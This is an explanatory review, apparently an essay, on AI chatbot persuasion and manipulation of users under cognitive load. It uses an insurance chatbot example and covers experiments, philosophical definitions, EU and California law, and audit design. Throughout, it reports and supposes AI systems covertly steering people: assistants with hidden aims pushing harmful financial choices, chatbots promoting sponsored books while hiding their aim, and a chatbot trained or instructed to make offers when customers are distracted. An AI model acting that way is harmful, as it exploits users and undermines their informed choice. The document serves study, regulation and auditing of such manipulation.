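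Persuasion also doesn't have to last to affect a purchase. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but a customer who is persuaded just long enough to agree to an insurance policy can be committed to a year of premiums.

People also hear about economic policy from the news and their relatives, who may contradict the chatbot. Few people have a firm opinion about their insurance excess, and probably nobody else will mention it to them that week. But insurance customers can compare prices, and they know the insurer wants to sell them something, so they have more reason to be on guard than someone who asks a general assistant about the economy.

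The eight-week experiment is good evidence against large covert effects on political opinions, but weak evidence about defaults and purchases. It also didn't vary cognitive load, so it can't show whether the covert arguments worked better on tired or busy users.

### When people have something to lose

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders. Of their 12 estimates, ten concerned attitudes, one intentions and one behaviour in a quiz. One test suggested that smaller studies reported unusual results, though another gave no sign of missing studies. Selective publication could make laboratory effects look larger than they are, as it seems to have done for ego depletion.

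Later experiments did measure behaviour. In a follow-up to the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had people chat with an AI or a professional fundraiser, then let them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of either conversation on their donations.

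In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

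The effects were smaller on some other actions, even after the same conversation. In the first experiment, the AI raised donations by only 8 pence on average. Participants could also click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, and the AI added 2.3 clicks.

An AI's effect on opinions was also a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies increased signing most, by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and changed behaviour mostly among people who did.

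An insurance customer who already likes their current plan may need only a push to renew it, but a customer who dislikes the plan has to change their mind first. An experiment that asks customers how much they like a plan could miss the effect of the push.

### Harmful choices with nothing at risk

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, presented 233 people with decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive product for a money decision or self-blame for an emotional problem. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Some assistants were set up to help, some were given a hidden aim, and some were given a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

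| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Money | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Sabour and colleagues report two different figures for some of the financial results, so the hidden aim raised harmful shifts by either 26 or 33 points, depending on which figure is used. Both increases are large, but only about 40 people used each kind of assistant in each domain.

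The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants who chose an overpriced product paid nothing for it, so they had little reason to check what the assistant said. The effects were probably larger than they would be with real money. But the results could understate the effects on vulnerable people, because the researchers screened out anyone whose health put them at risk of distress.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real stakes on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well those tactics work. A model may use a tactic often in conversations with little effect on people.

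### Choosing a book from a chatbot

The experiment closest to the insurance example involved shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an ebook to receive after the study. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants then said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured.

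| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first is the treatment most like a default, though participants still had to pick a book. It raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points compared with search, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share by nearly 39 points. A company might therefore do better by arguing for its preferred product than by changing how the options are arranged.

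These participants weren't under any added load, so the experiment leaves open whether load would have raised 61% further.

Most participants also cared little about the book. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, more than 60% took the dollar. In a pilot study, almost everyone took $2. People who barely care which book they get have little reason to resist a recommendation, so these results probably overstate how easily a recommendation would sway someone choosing an insurance policy that costs hundreds of pounds. They may be a better guide to small purchases, which people make much more often.

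There is some evidence that a short conversation with an AI can also affect larger sums, such as household spending, even when nobody is trying to sell anything. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most of them asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending.

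### Free to leave or ask again

Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, so participants may give it more attention than they would elsewhere. In the debater experiments, people could end a conversation after two exchanges, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think this engagement would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Someone at home can close the app, ask a friend or ask another chatbot the same question.

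This freedom should make laboratory effects larger than ordinary ones, but it protects people only if they use it. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, then gave them a second chance to swap their book for $1. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Most people stuck with a choice that the chatbot had influenced, though they may simply have liked the book.

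Asking the insurer's chatbot again may not help the customer much either. An independent source would provide a better check, but the busiest customers have the least time to consult one.

### One conversation or many

Follow-ups to the 2025 experiments and the debater experiments found that one conversation usually has only a modest lasting effect on opinions. But people may talk to the same assistant hundreds of times a year, which one-session experiments can't reproduce. If each conversation renewed the effect before it faded, the total could be larger than any experiment has found. People could also learn to discount the advice, as participants did when Claude kept giving them wrong answers in a quiz. The eight weeks of covert argument produced no large build-up, but that may be only because the policy seldom came up.

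In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that measuring opinions before and after one session also misses what people think they are talking to. They analysed transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they considered the chatbot naive or too trusting of official sources. One user may see the insurance chatbot as a neutral expert and another as a salesperson, and months of use could strengthen either view.

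### Loads that people can put down

Laboratory experiments could overstate the effects of cognitive load because some everyday loads are easier to relieve. Participants may have to keep a string of digits in mind, while a customer using a chatbot can scroll up to find an earlier quotation. Other loads are harder to escape, such as being ill, worrying about money or looking after a child while answering the chatbot's questions. Volunteers usually take part at a convenient time, and people under the most strain may not sign up at all, in which case experiments can't show how load affects them.

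Long working hours are a natural test of decision fatigue, and the helpline nurses showed no sign of it, though they had training that customers lack. Real conversations can also inform people while adding to their mental load. So even if a memory load strengthened framing effects by ten points in a laboratory, an equally demanding insurance chat might strengthen them less, or not at all.

### Less effort, but also less scrutiny?

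If chatbots usually lower mental effort, as they did in the two studies that Pilli and Nallur cite, the worry about overloaded users applies only to badly designed or deliberately demanding conversations. Lower effort doesn't guarantee better judgement, however. The capacity that a chatbot frees up helps a person resist a bad recommendation only if they use it to examine the recommendation. A simple formula separates the two conditions:

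share who check = share able to check × share of those who bother

A chatbot could reduce cognitive load and scrutiny at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people on an ordinary website are able to check a recommendation and 60% of those do, so 42% check it. If a chatbot makes 90% able to check but leads only 30% of those to do so, 27% check it.

Some experiments fit this pattern. Tomaino found that people argue less with a partner they believe is an AI, even without added load. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than people who used search, but were no more confident that the book suited them. In the inflation experiment, Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the conversation changed people's spending but did little to change their understanding of economic concepts, so people may have followed the advice without learning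 enough to judge it.

None of these three experiments measured mental effort, so they don't prove that ease caused the lack of scrutiny. People who trust good advice without studying it may also be using their time sensibly.

Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a memory task and a reward to the book experiment. If people miss the promotion because they are overloaded, having to remember digits should make them miss it more often. Paying them to find promoted books should help more if they miss it because they aren't looking. The warning and labels roughly doubled accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%, which suggests that people missed the promotion partly because they weren't paying attention. Yet the share who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so helping people notice a promotion may not be enough to help them resist it.

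### Scripts, orders and adaptation

Fixed scripts probably understate what a determined company could do, because its chatbot could adapt to each customer and learn from millions of earlier conversations. But the experiments so far suggest that clever tactics add less than one might expect. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, giving assistants with a hidden aim a list of psychological tactics made them no more effective at changing decisions. In the second petition experiment, the best of eight strategies beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Simon notes that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics added little in the largest British study. However, none of these systems was trained on real customers for months, with sales as feedback.

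Many experiments instruct a model to persuade, whereas people mostly use assistants that have no such instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two and found that telling a model to argue for one side sharply increased its effect on people's political choices. Ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out any effect large enough to matter by the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

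A model may also behave differently in a consumer app than in an experiment, so even a sound experiment may not describe the system most customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, points out that shoppers don't normally use the programming interfaces through which researchers often test models. It therefore also collected answers to 117 real shopping questions from the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

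### What everyday conversations contain

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in conversations where nobody had asked for it. They took questions from Reddit about marketing, politics and mental health, along with requests for simple explanations. Language models played both the user and the assistant, and another model labelled the assistant's persuasion techniques.

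| Share of replies containing | Language models | People on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Any persuasive technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| An appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | About 5% |

The assistants used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. A definition this broad doesn't distinguish helpful advice from a sales pitch, since an appeal to logic may just be a good explanation. Framing is more relevant here, but in this study the term means a style of presenting information, and the label doesn't show that different wording would have changed anyone's choice.

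The conversations were also simulated, and the human replies were the most popular comments on each post. Reddit commenters sometimes used threats or time pressure, while the assistants rarely or never did. This is mildly reassuring for the insurance customer, but a company could instruct its chatbot to set deadlines.

Records of real conversations have a different weakness. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 317 records from a database owned by Aiso, a company that helps brands improve how they appear in AI answers. He found 67 separate cases in which someone wanted help with a purchase, mostly hotels and travel. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them and never advised the person to postpone or abandon the purchase.

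The person wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 cases. In 47 messages, these people asked for more options, prices and practical details, and one rejected the suggestions as too expensive and too far away. Nobody reported buying anything or giving up, though many may have done one or the other after closing the chat. The sample is small and a single AI produced the labels, but even a much larger sample would leave most outcomes unknown, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what they decided.

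These records contain little sign of long, exhausting sales conversations. In 49 of the 67 cases, no message about the purchase followed the assistant's reply, though some of the records may be incomplete. An assistant that replies only once has little opportunity to tire anyone, and much less than a chatbot that makes customers complete an insurance application.

Many people may have bought something on a chatbot's recommendation even if each conversation has only a small effect. In one survey that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had made such a purchase, and a similar share said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. If each conversation about a purchase had a 4.2% chance of leading someone to buy on the chatbot's recommendation, 57.5% of people would report at least one such purchase after 20 conversations. The survey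 also can't show how many of those people would have bought the same thing anyway.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in studies, its influence should be visible by now, and that it isn't. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of overwhelming political influence, but a weaker one to claims of small commercial effects, which neither chat records nor ordinary observation would reveal.

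### One point among ten million people

Even an effect too small for any individual to notice can matter when a system has millions of users. If a chatbot shifts a choice by one percentage point among ten million people, it changes the outcome of 100,000 decisions on balance. But that number depends on how many people face the choice and how much of a laboratory effect survives:

changed decisions = users × share who face the choice × laboratory effect × share of the effect that transfers

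The examples below start with a laboratory effect of ten points, which is roughly how much Hinson and colleagues found the framing effect increased when people had to remember letters. The other figures are assumptions.

| Users | Share who face the choice | Share of the effect that transfers | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 5% | 10% | 5,000 |
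| 10 million | 100% | None | 0 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for cognitive load. The first row isn't a forecast. The last row is still possible because it isn't certain that load strengthens the effect of framing even in the laboratory.

A company would also have to consider the customers it might lose. Suppose a demanding chat persuades 100,000 people to take a plan that earns the insurer an extra £30 each, or £3 million in total. If the chat also annoys 50,000 people into leaving, and each would have brought in £80, the insurer loses £4 million, more than it gained.

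Outside researchers would find it very hard to detect an effect of one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of finding that load strengthens a default's influence by that much, when about half of people choose the default, they would need almost 80,000 people in each of four groups, or more than 300,000 in total. That is about 100 times as many as took part in the eight-week experiment, but only about 3% of the customers of an insurer with ten million.

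## When exploiting a loaded user counts as manipulation, and what protects users

By most definitions, an insurer that tells its chatbot to wait until customers are distracted is trying to manipulate them. Philosophers disagree more about whether it is manipulation when a chatbot learned similar behaviour in training, or when it steers a tired customer towards a good plan. EU law bans some manipulative AI even if nobody intended the manipulation, but only where significant harm is likely. One overpriced insurance policy may not be harmful enough. Researchers have tested few safeguards on people under cognitive load, and telling people to think carefully did not weaken the effect of a default option.

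Four versions of the insurance chatbot show where the definitions and laws disagree:

- The accidental chatbot is confusing because somebody designed it badly. It gives nine prices in nine messages, and some customers give up and keep their plan.
- The helpful chatbot notices that a customer is tired and preselects the plan that best fits their answers.
- The trained chatbot has learned to make its offers late in a chat, because its training rewarded engagement. Nobody at the company intended this.
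- The instructed chatbot has orders to hold its offer until the customer seems distracted.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers a person's decision by exploiting weak points in how they decide, and the person couldn't easily find out what was affecting them. The instructed chatbot fits this definition because its customer can read every word of the offer but can't tell why it arrived while they were on the phone. The accidental chatbot doesn't fit, because nobody meant to influence anyone. The trained chatbot doesn't fit either, unless we credit the model with intentions or the company notices the pattern in its sales data and decides to keep it.

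The helpful chatbot is harder to classify. A nudge is a change to how a choice is presented, made to influence what people choose. Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level. Silently preselecting a plan resembles the cafeteria's food placement, but the default is more like a nutrition label if the chatbot explains that it chose the plan because the customer owns few valuables.

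Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this definition, because most people would call them manipulation even though nothing about them is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this objection in a survey of rival accounts. Many of the appeals that companion apps make when users say goodbye are just as open.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means influencing people without any deliberation on their part, as subliminal advertising is popularly thought to do, none of the four chatbots manipulates anyone, because the customer reads a question and answers it. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition is too broad, because it includes dressing up for a job interview. Intermediate definitions count influence that makes a person's reasoning worse, and several also require intent.

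In the experiment with green fittings, load didn't strengthen the default, which complicates this approach. If a default bypasses reason, it may also do so with customers who aren't tired, in which case tiredness isn't what makes it manipulative.

In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to put someone in a faulty state of mind, such as holding a false belief, feeling an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or overlooking what matters for the choice. The instructed chatbot looks for customers who are already distracted, so the insurer could reply that the chatbot didn't distract them. But it still tries to use their distraction to get a decision. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 adds cases where influence works because people act against their better judgement. That would cover pressure on a tired customer who knows they should compare plans but says yes to end the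 chat.

Michael Cholbi has suggested that ego depletion can lead people to form intentions that don't reflect their values, because it wears down their resistance to temptation. This would explain why exhausting a customer is wrong, but the large replications found little or no ego depletion, so the explanation may apply to few real customers.

On Noggle's approach, the helpful chatbot isn't manipulative if the customer correctly believes that the plan suits them. The case is less clear if the insurer sincerely recommends a bad plan. Some philosophers judge the fault by the influencer's own beliefs, which would clear the insurer of manipulation, while others judge it by the facts.

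### A definition without intent

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote their definitions for AI systems. They use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

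1. It is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

This definition doesn't require intent, so the trained chatbot can be manipulative. The accidental chatbot could be too, if its confusing messages lead up to a question that exploits the customer's tendency to keep their current plan. The helpful chatbot may improve the customer's decision while reducing their autonomy, and the definition doesn't settle how to weigh the two.

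The word "likely" makes the verdict depend on evidence that distraction makes customers easier to sway. If it doesn't, the instructed chatbot's timing isn't likely to change anything, so the timing alone wouldn't make its output manipulative. On the hidden-influence view, the insurer would still have attempted manipulation, just as a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has attempted theft.

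El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. A chatbot that sends twelve accurate, relevant figures about burst pipes may still overwhelm the customer.

| Chatbot | Hidden influence | Making reasoning worse | Inducing a fault | El-Sayed and colleagues |
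|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | Only if intent isn't required | No | Possibly |
| Helpful | If the default is hidden and exploits a weakness | Probably not | No, if the plan suits the customer | Unclear |
| Trained | Not without intent | Only if intent isn't required | Not without an attempt | Yes, if the timing is likely to work |
| Instructed | Yes | Yes, if the timing works | Probably | Yes, if the timing is likely to work |

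### Intent and benefit

If manipulation requires intent, companies have an incentive not to find out what their systems have learned. Michael Klenk's account avoids this by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator disregards whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. A company that rewards a chatbot for engagement and never checks how the chatbot gets it would meet this description. A company that merely wrote confusing messages probably wouldn't, because it wasn't trying to influence anyone.

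Definitions also differ on whether influence that benefits the person can be manipulation. Sabour and colleagues contrast beneficial persuasion with potentially harmful manipulation, which would make the helpful chatbot acceptable. Susser and colleagues think manipulation that benefits someone can be justified but is still manipulation. On their view, the helpful chatbot should explain its default if the default would help customers just as much when explained.

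Some customers will happen to be distracted when an insurer asks about renewal, but this doesn't justify waiting until they are. The insurer could also argue that it has to ask at some moment and in some words, so it can't avoid influencing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

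### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the bans two days later, though they aren't binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) requires:

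1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that people wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

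The guidelines add that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to notice and quiet messages masked by other sounds. A distracted customer can still read the insurer's offer, so the offer fits better under manipulative techniques. The guidelines describe these as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors that make people more susceptible. Tiredness and distraction are plausibly such situational factors.

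Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", under the guidelines what a technique can do matters as well as what the company intended, so the ban can apply to the trained chatbot. It does not apply if the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. The accidental chatbot probably uses no manipulative technique, and the helpful one causes no significant harm.

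The biggest obstacle to using Article 5 against the insurer is proving significant harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible it is, and on how vulnerable the people affected are. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effects on individuals must also be significant in each case. If a demanding chat leads many customers to overpay by £30 each, a regulator might struggle to show significant harm to any one of them. The case would be much stronger if the chat led to a cancelled policy that left a family uninsured when a fire broke out.

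Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It has the same requirements about distortion and harm. Mental overload isn't on that list, although an overloaded person may also be elderly, disabled or poor.

The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires less proof than the AI Act. A regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision about a transaction. The directive may therefore be more useful against an insurer that takes a little money from each of many customers.

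### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would carry over the existing rules and add new ones on manipulative and addictive design. It was still a proposal in early December. Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

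Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's existing ban on manipulative interfaces, in the Digital Services Act, covers only online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, but Article 10 would cover an insurer's own website. Its core wording requires neither intent nor significant harm, so even the chatbot that confuses customers by accident might break it if its messages materially distort what they buy.

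The proposal also covers a broader range of vulnerability than Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, including "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereavement could qualify, but forty minutes of insurance questions probably wouldn't. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances can make a person vulnerable. They also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision about a transaction. That could bring the appeals the companion apps make when users say goodbye under consumer law, even when nobody buys anything.

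| Chatbot | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), in force | Digital Fairness Act, Article 10, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| Helpful | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Trained | Covered if significant harm is likely | Probably covered |
| Instructed | Covered if significant harm is likely | Very probably covered |

How both rules apply to the trained and instructed chatbots may depend on whether the timing has any effect. Under the AI Act, a regulator could instead rely on the company's aim, but would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

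Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. This criticism matters especially for users under cognitive load, who are less able to find a setting or read a disclosure.

### California's break reminders

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, addresses long conversations with companion chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover any of the four insurance chatbots.

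It would apply to companion apps that behaved in the same ways, whatever their makers intended, but it regulates the length of the conversation, not the timing of offers. An app could wait for a teenager to become distracted, make its offer after 20 minutes, and still comply with the rule on breaks. Three hours is far longer than the chats in any of the experiments on companion apps, so those experiments can't show whether the reminder works.

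### Safeguards that change the message

A chatbot could state both frames, for example by saying that the insurer pays 95% of claims and refuses 5%. This takes little effort and gives people a fuller description. But completing the descriptions in the disease problem didn't remove the framing effect, and none of the experiments described above tested whether seeing both frames helps people under load. Even if the insurer randomised the order so that neither frame had an overall advantage, each customer would still see one first.

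The evidence is better for shortening answers, since an AI limited to short, slow replies was less persuasive. But a cap on message length could keep useful facts from customers or spread them over more messages. Putting nine prices in one table would be a better way to reduce load, because it removes no information.

### Safeguards that change the choice

Requiring an active choice removes the default. The customer picks a plan from a list, and nothing happens unless they do. This protects them from a bad default, but it takes more effort and they lose any helpful default.

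Asking customers what they need before mentioning their current plan may work better, as the experiment by Steffel and colleagues suggests. That experiment didn't impose any cognitive load, but the safeguard places little burden on customers and leaves a record that they or a regulator can compare with the customer's final plan.

Prompts to reflect have worked less well. Telling people to think carefully about the green fittings didn't weaken the default's effect. A prompt also gives a tired customer one more message to read. The warning and labels in the book experiment helped people notice the promotion but may not have changed their choices.

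### Safeguards that change the timing

Putting the decision early would help if people became easier to steer as a chat went on, but the experiments with companion apps and the study of helpline nurses give little support for that. It would also make the customer choose before learning how the plans differ.

A separate session avoids that problem if the chatbot saves a summary. The customer could compare plans one evening and decide the next day, when any tiredness has passed, with a clear comparison table in front of them. None of the experiments tested this. In the closest one, the book experiment, few people changed their minds after learning which books were sponsored, so a second look may do little for someone the first conversation has already convinced.

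Breaks should relieve tiredness, but they don't make nine scattered prices easier to compare, and a customer who returns after lunch may have forgotten many of them. The nurses' ratings just before and after breaks showed no evidence that breaks changed their decisions. Breaks may still help in other ways, such as by giving people time to ask a friend.

All these safeguards depend on the company using them in good faith. An insurer could add a reflection prompt and still instruct its chatbot to make offers when customers are distracted. A regulator therefore needs a way to test the chatbot under the conditions in which customers use it.

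### How to audit a chatbot

The auditor's main question is whether load makes customers more likely to keep a preselected option. Answering it requires four groups of customers. Half of the customers find plan A preselected, and the other half find plan B. Within each half, the auditor varies the load by giving some customers the facts about the plans in one table and the rest the same facts across nine messages.

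The facts, the final question and the total length of the chat should be the same in every group, so that the auditor can separate the effect of load from the effects of knowledge and tiredness. The auditor assigns each customer at random, records one choice from each, and then asks how demanding the chat was. Customers who leave early stay in the analysis as a separate outcome, because the demanding version may have driven them away.

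Suppose the audit produces these invented results.

| Share choosing plan A | A preselected | B preselected | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in one table | 58% | 48% | 10 points |
| Facts across nine messages | 62% | 46% | 16 points |

Moderation by load is 16 − 10 = 6 points. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four groups)

where *p* is the share choosing plan A in a group and *n* is the number of people in it. With 4,000 people per group, the margin is about 3 points, so the audit shows that load strengthened the default. Groups as small as those in Pilli and Nallur's experiments couldn't show this.

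The auditor should set a limit in advance on how much more a chatbot may sway users under cognitive load than other users. The chatbot passes only if the whole plausible range for that difference lies below the limit. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because a company could get one by running a tiny audit. Getting the margin of error down to 3 percentage points takes about 4,300 people per group when the share making a given choice is near 50%.

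A larger bias under load doesn't prove harm, because tired people may be right to rely on a good default. To test for harm, the auditor could preselect a plan that gives the same cover as another at a higher price, and refund anyone who chooses it. If more people accept the worse plan under load, load has made their decisions worse. The auditor should also report the bias in the easy version, because a default that moves customers who aren't under load by 20 points is a concern even if load adds nothing.

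This experiment fixes when the offer is made, so it would miss any timing the chatbot has learned in training. The auditor also needs to let the system run freely and record when it makes offers. If offers follow demanding questions more often than they would on a random schedule, the chatbot is probably timing them that way. Simulated customers are good enough for this step because the auditor is measuring the chatbot's behaviour, not how people respond. The next step is to randomise the timing of offers to real customers and see whether it changes what they buy.

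None of these tests can establish intent. For that, an auditor would have to read the instructions given to the instructed chatbot or, for the trained one, the company's records of what it rewarded and what it knew about the results. A company has its own reason to run these tests, because under the Commission's guidelines it can excuse an incidental effect only if it took appropriate preventive measures. That is hard to argue if it never checked when its chatbot makes offers.
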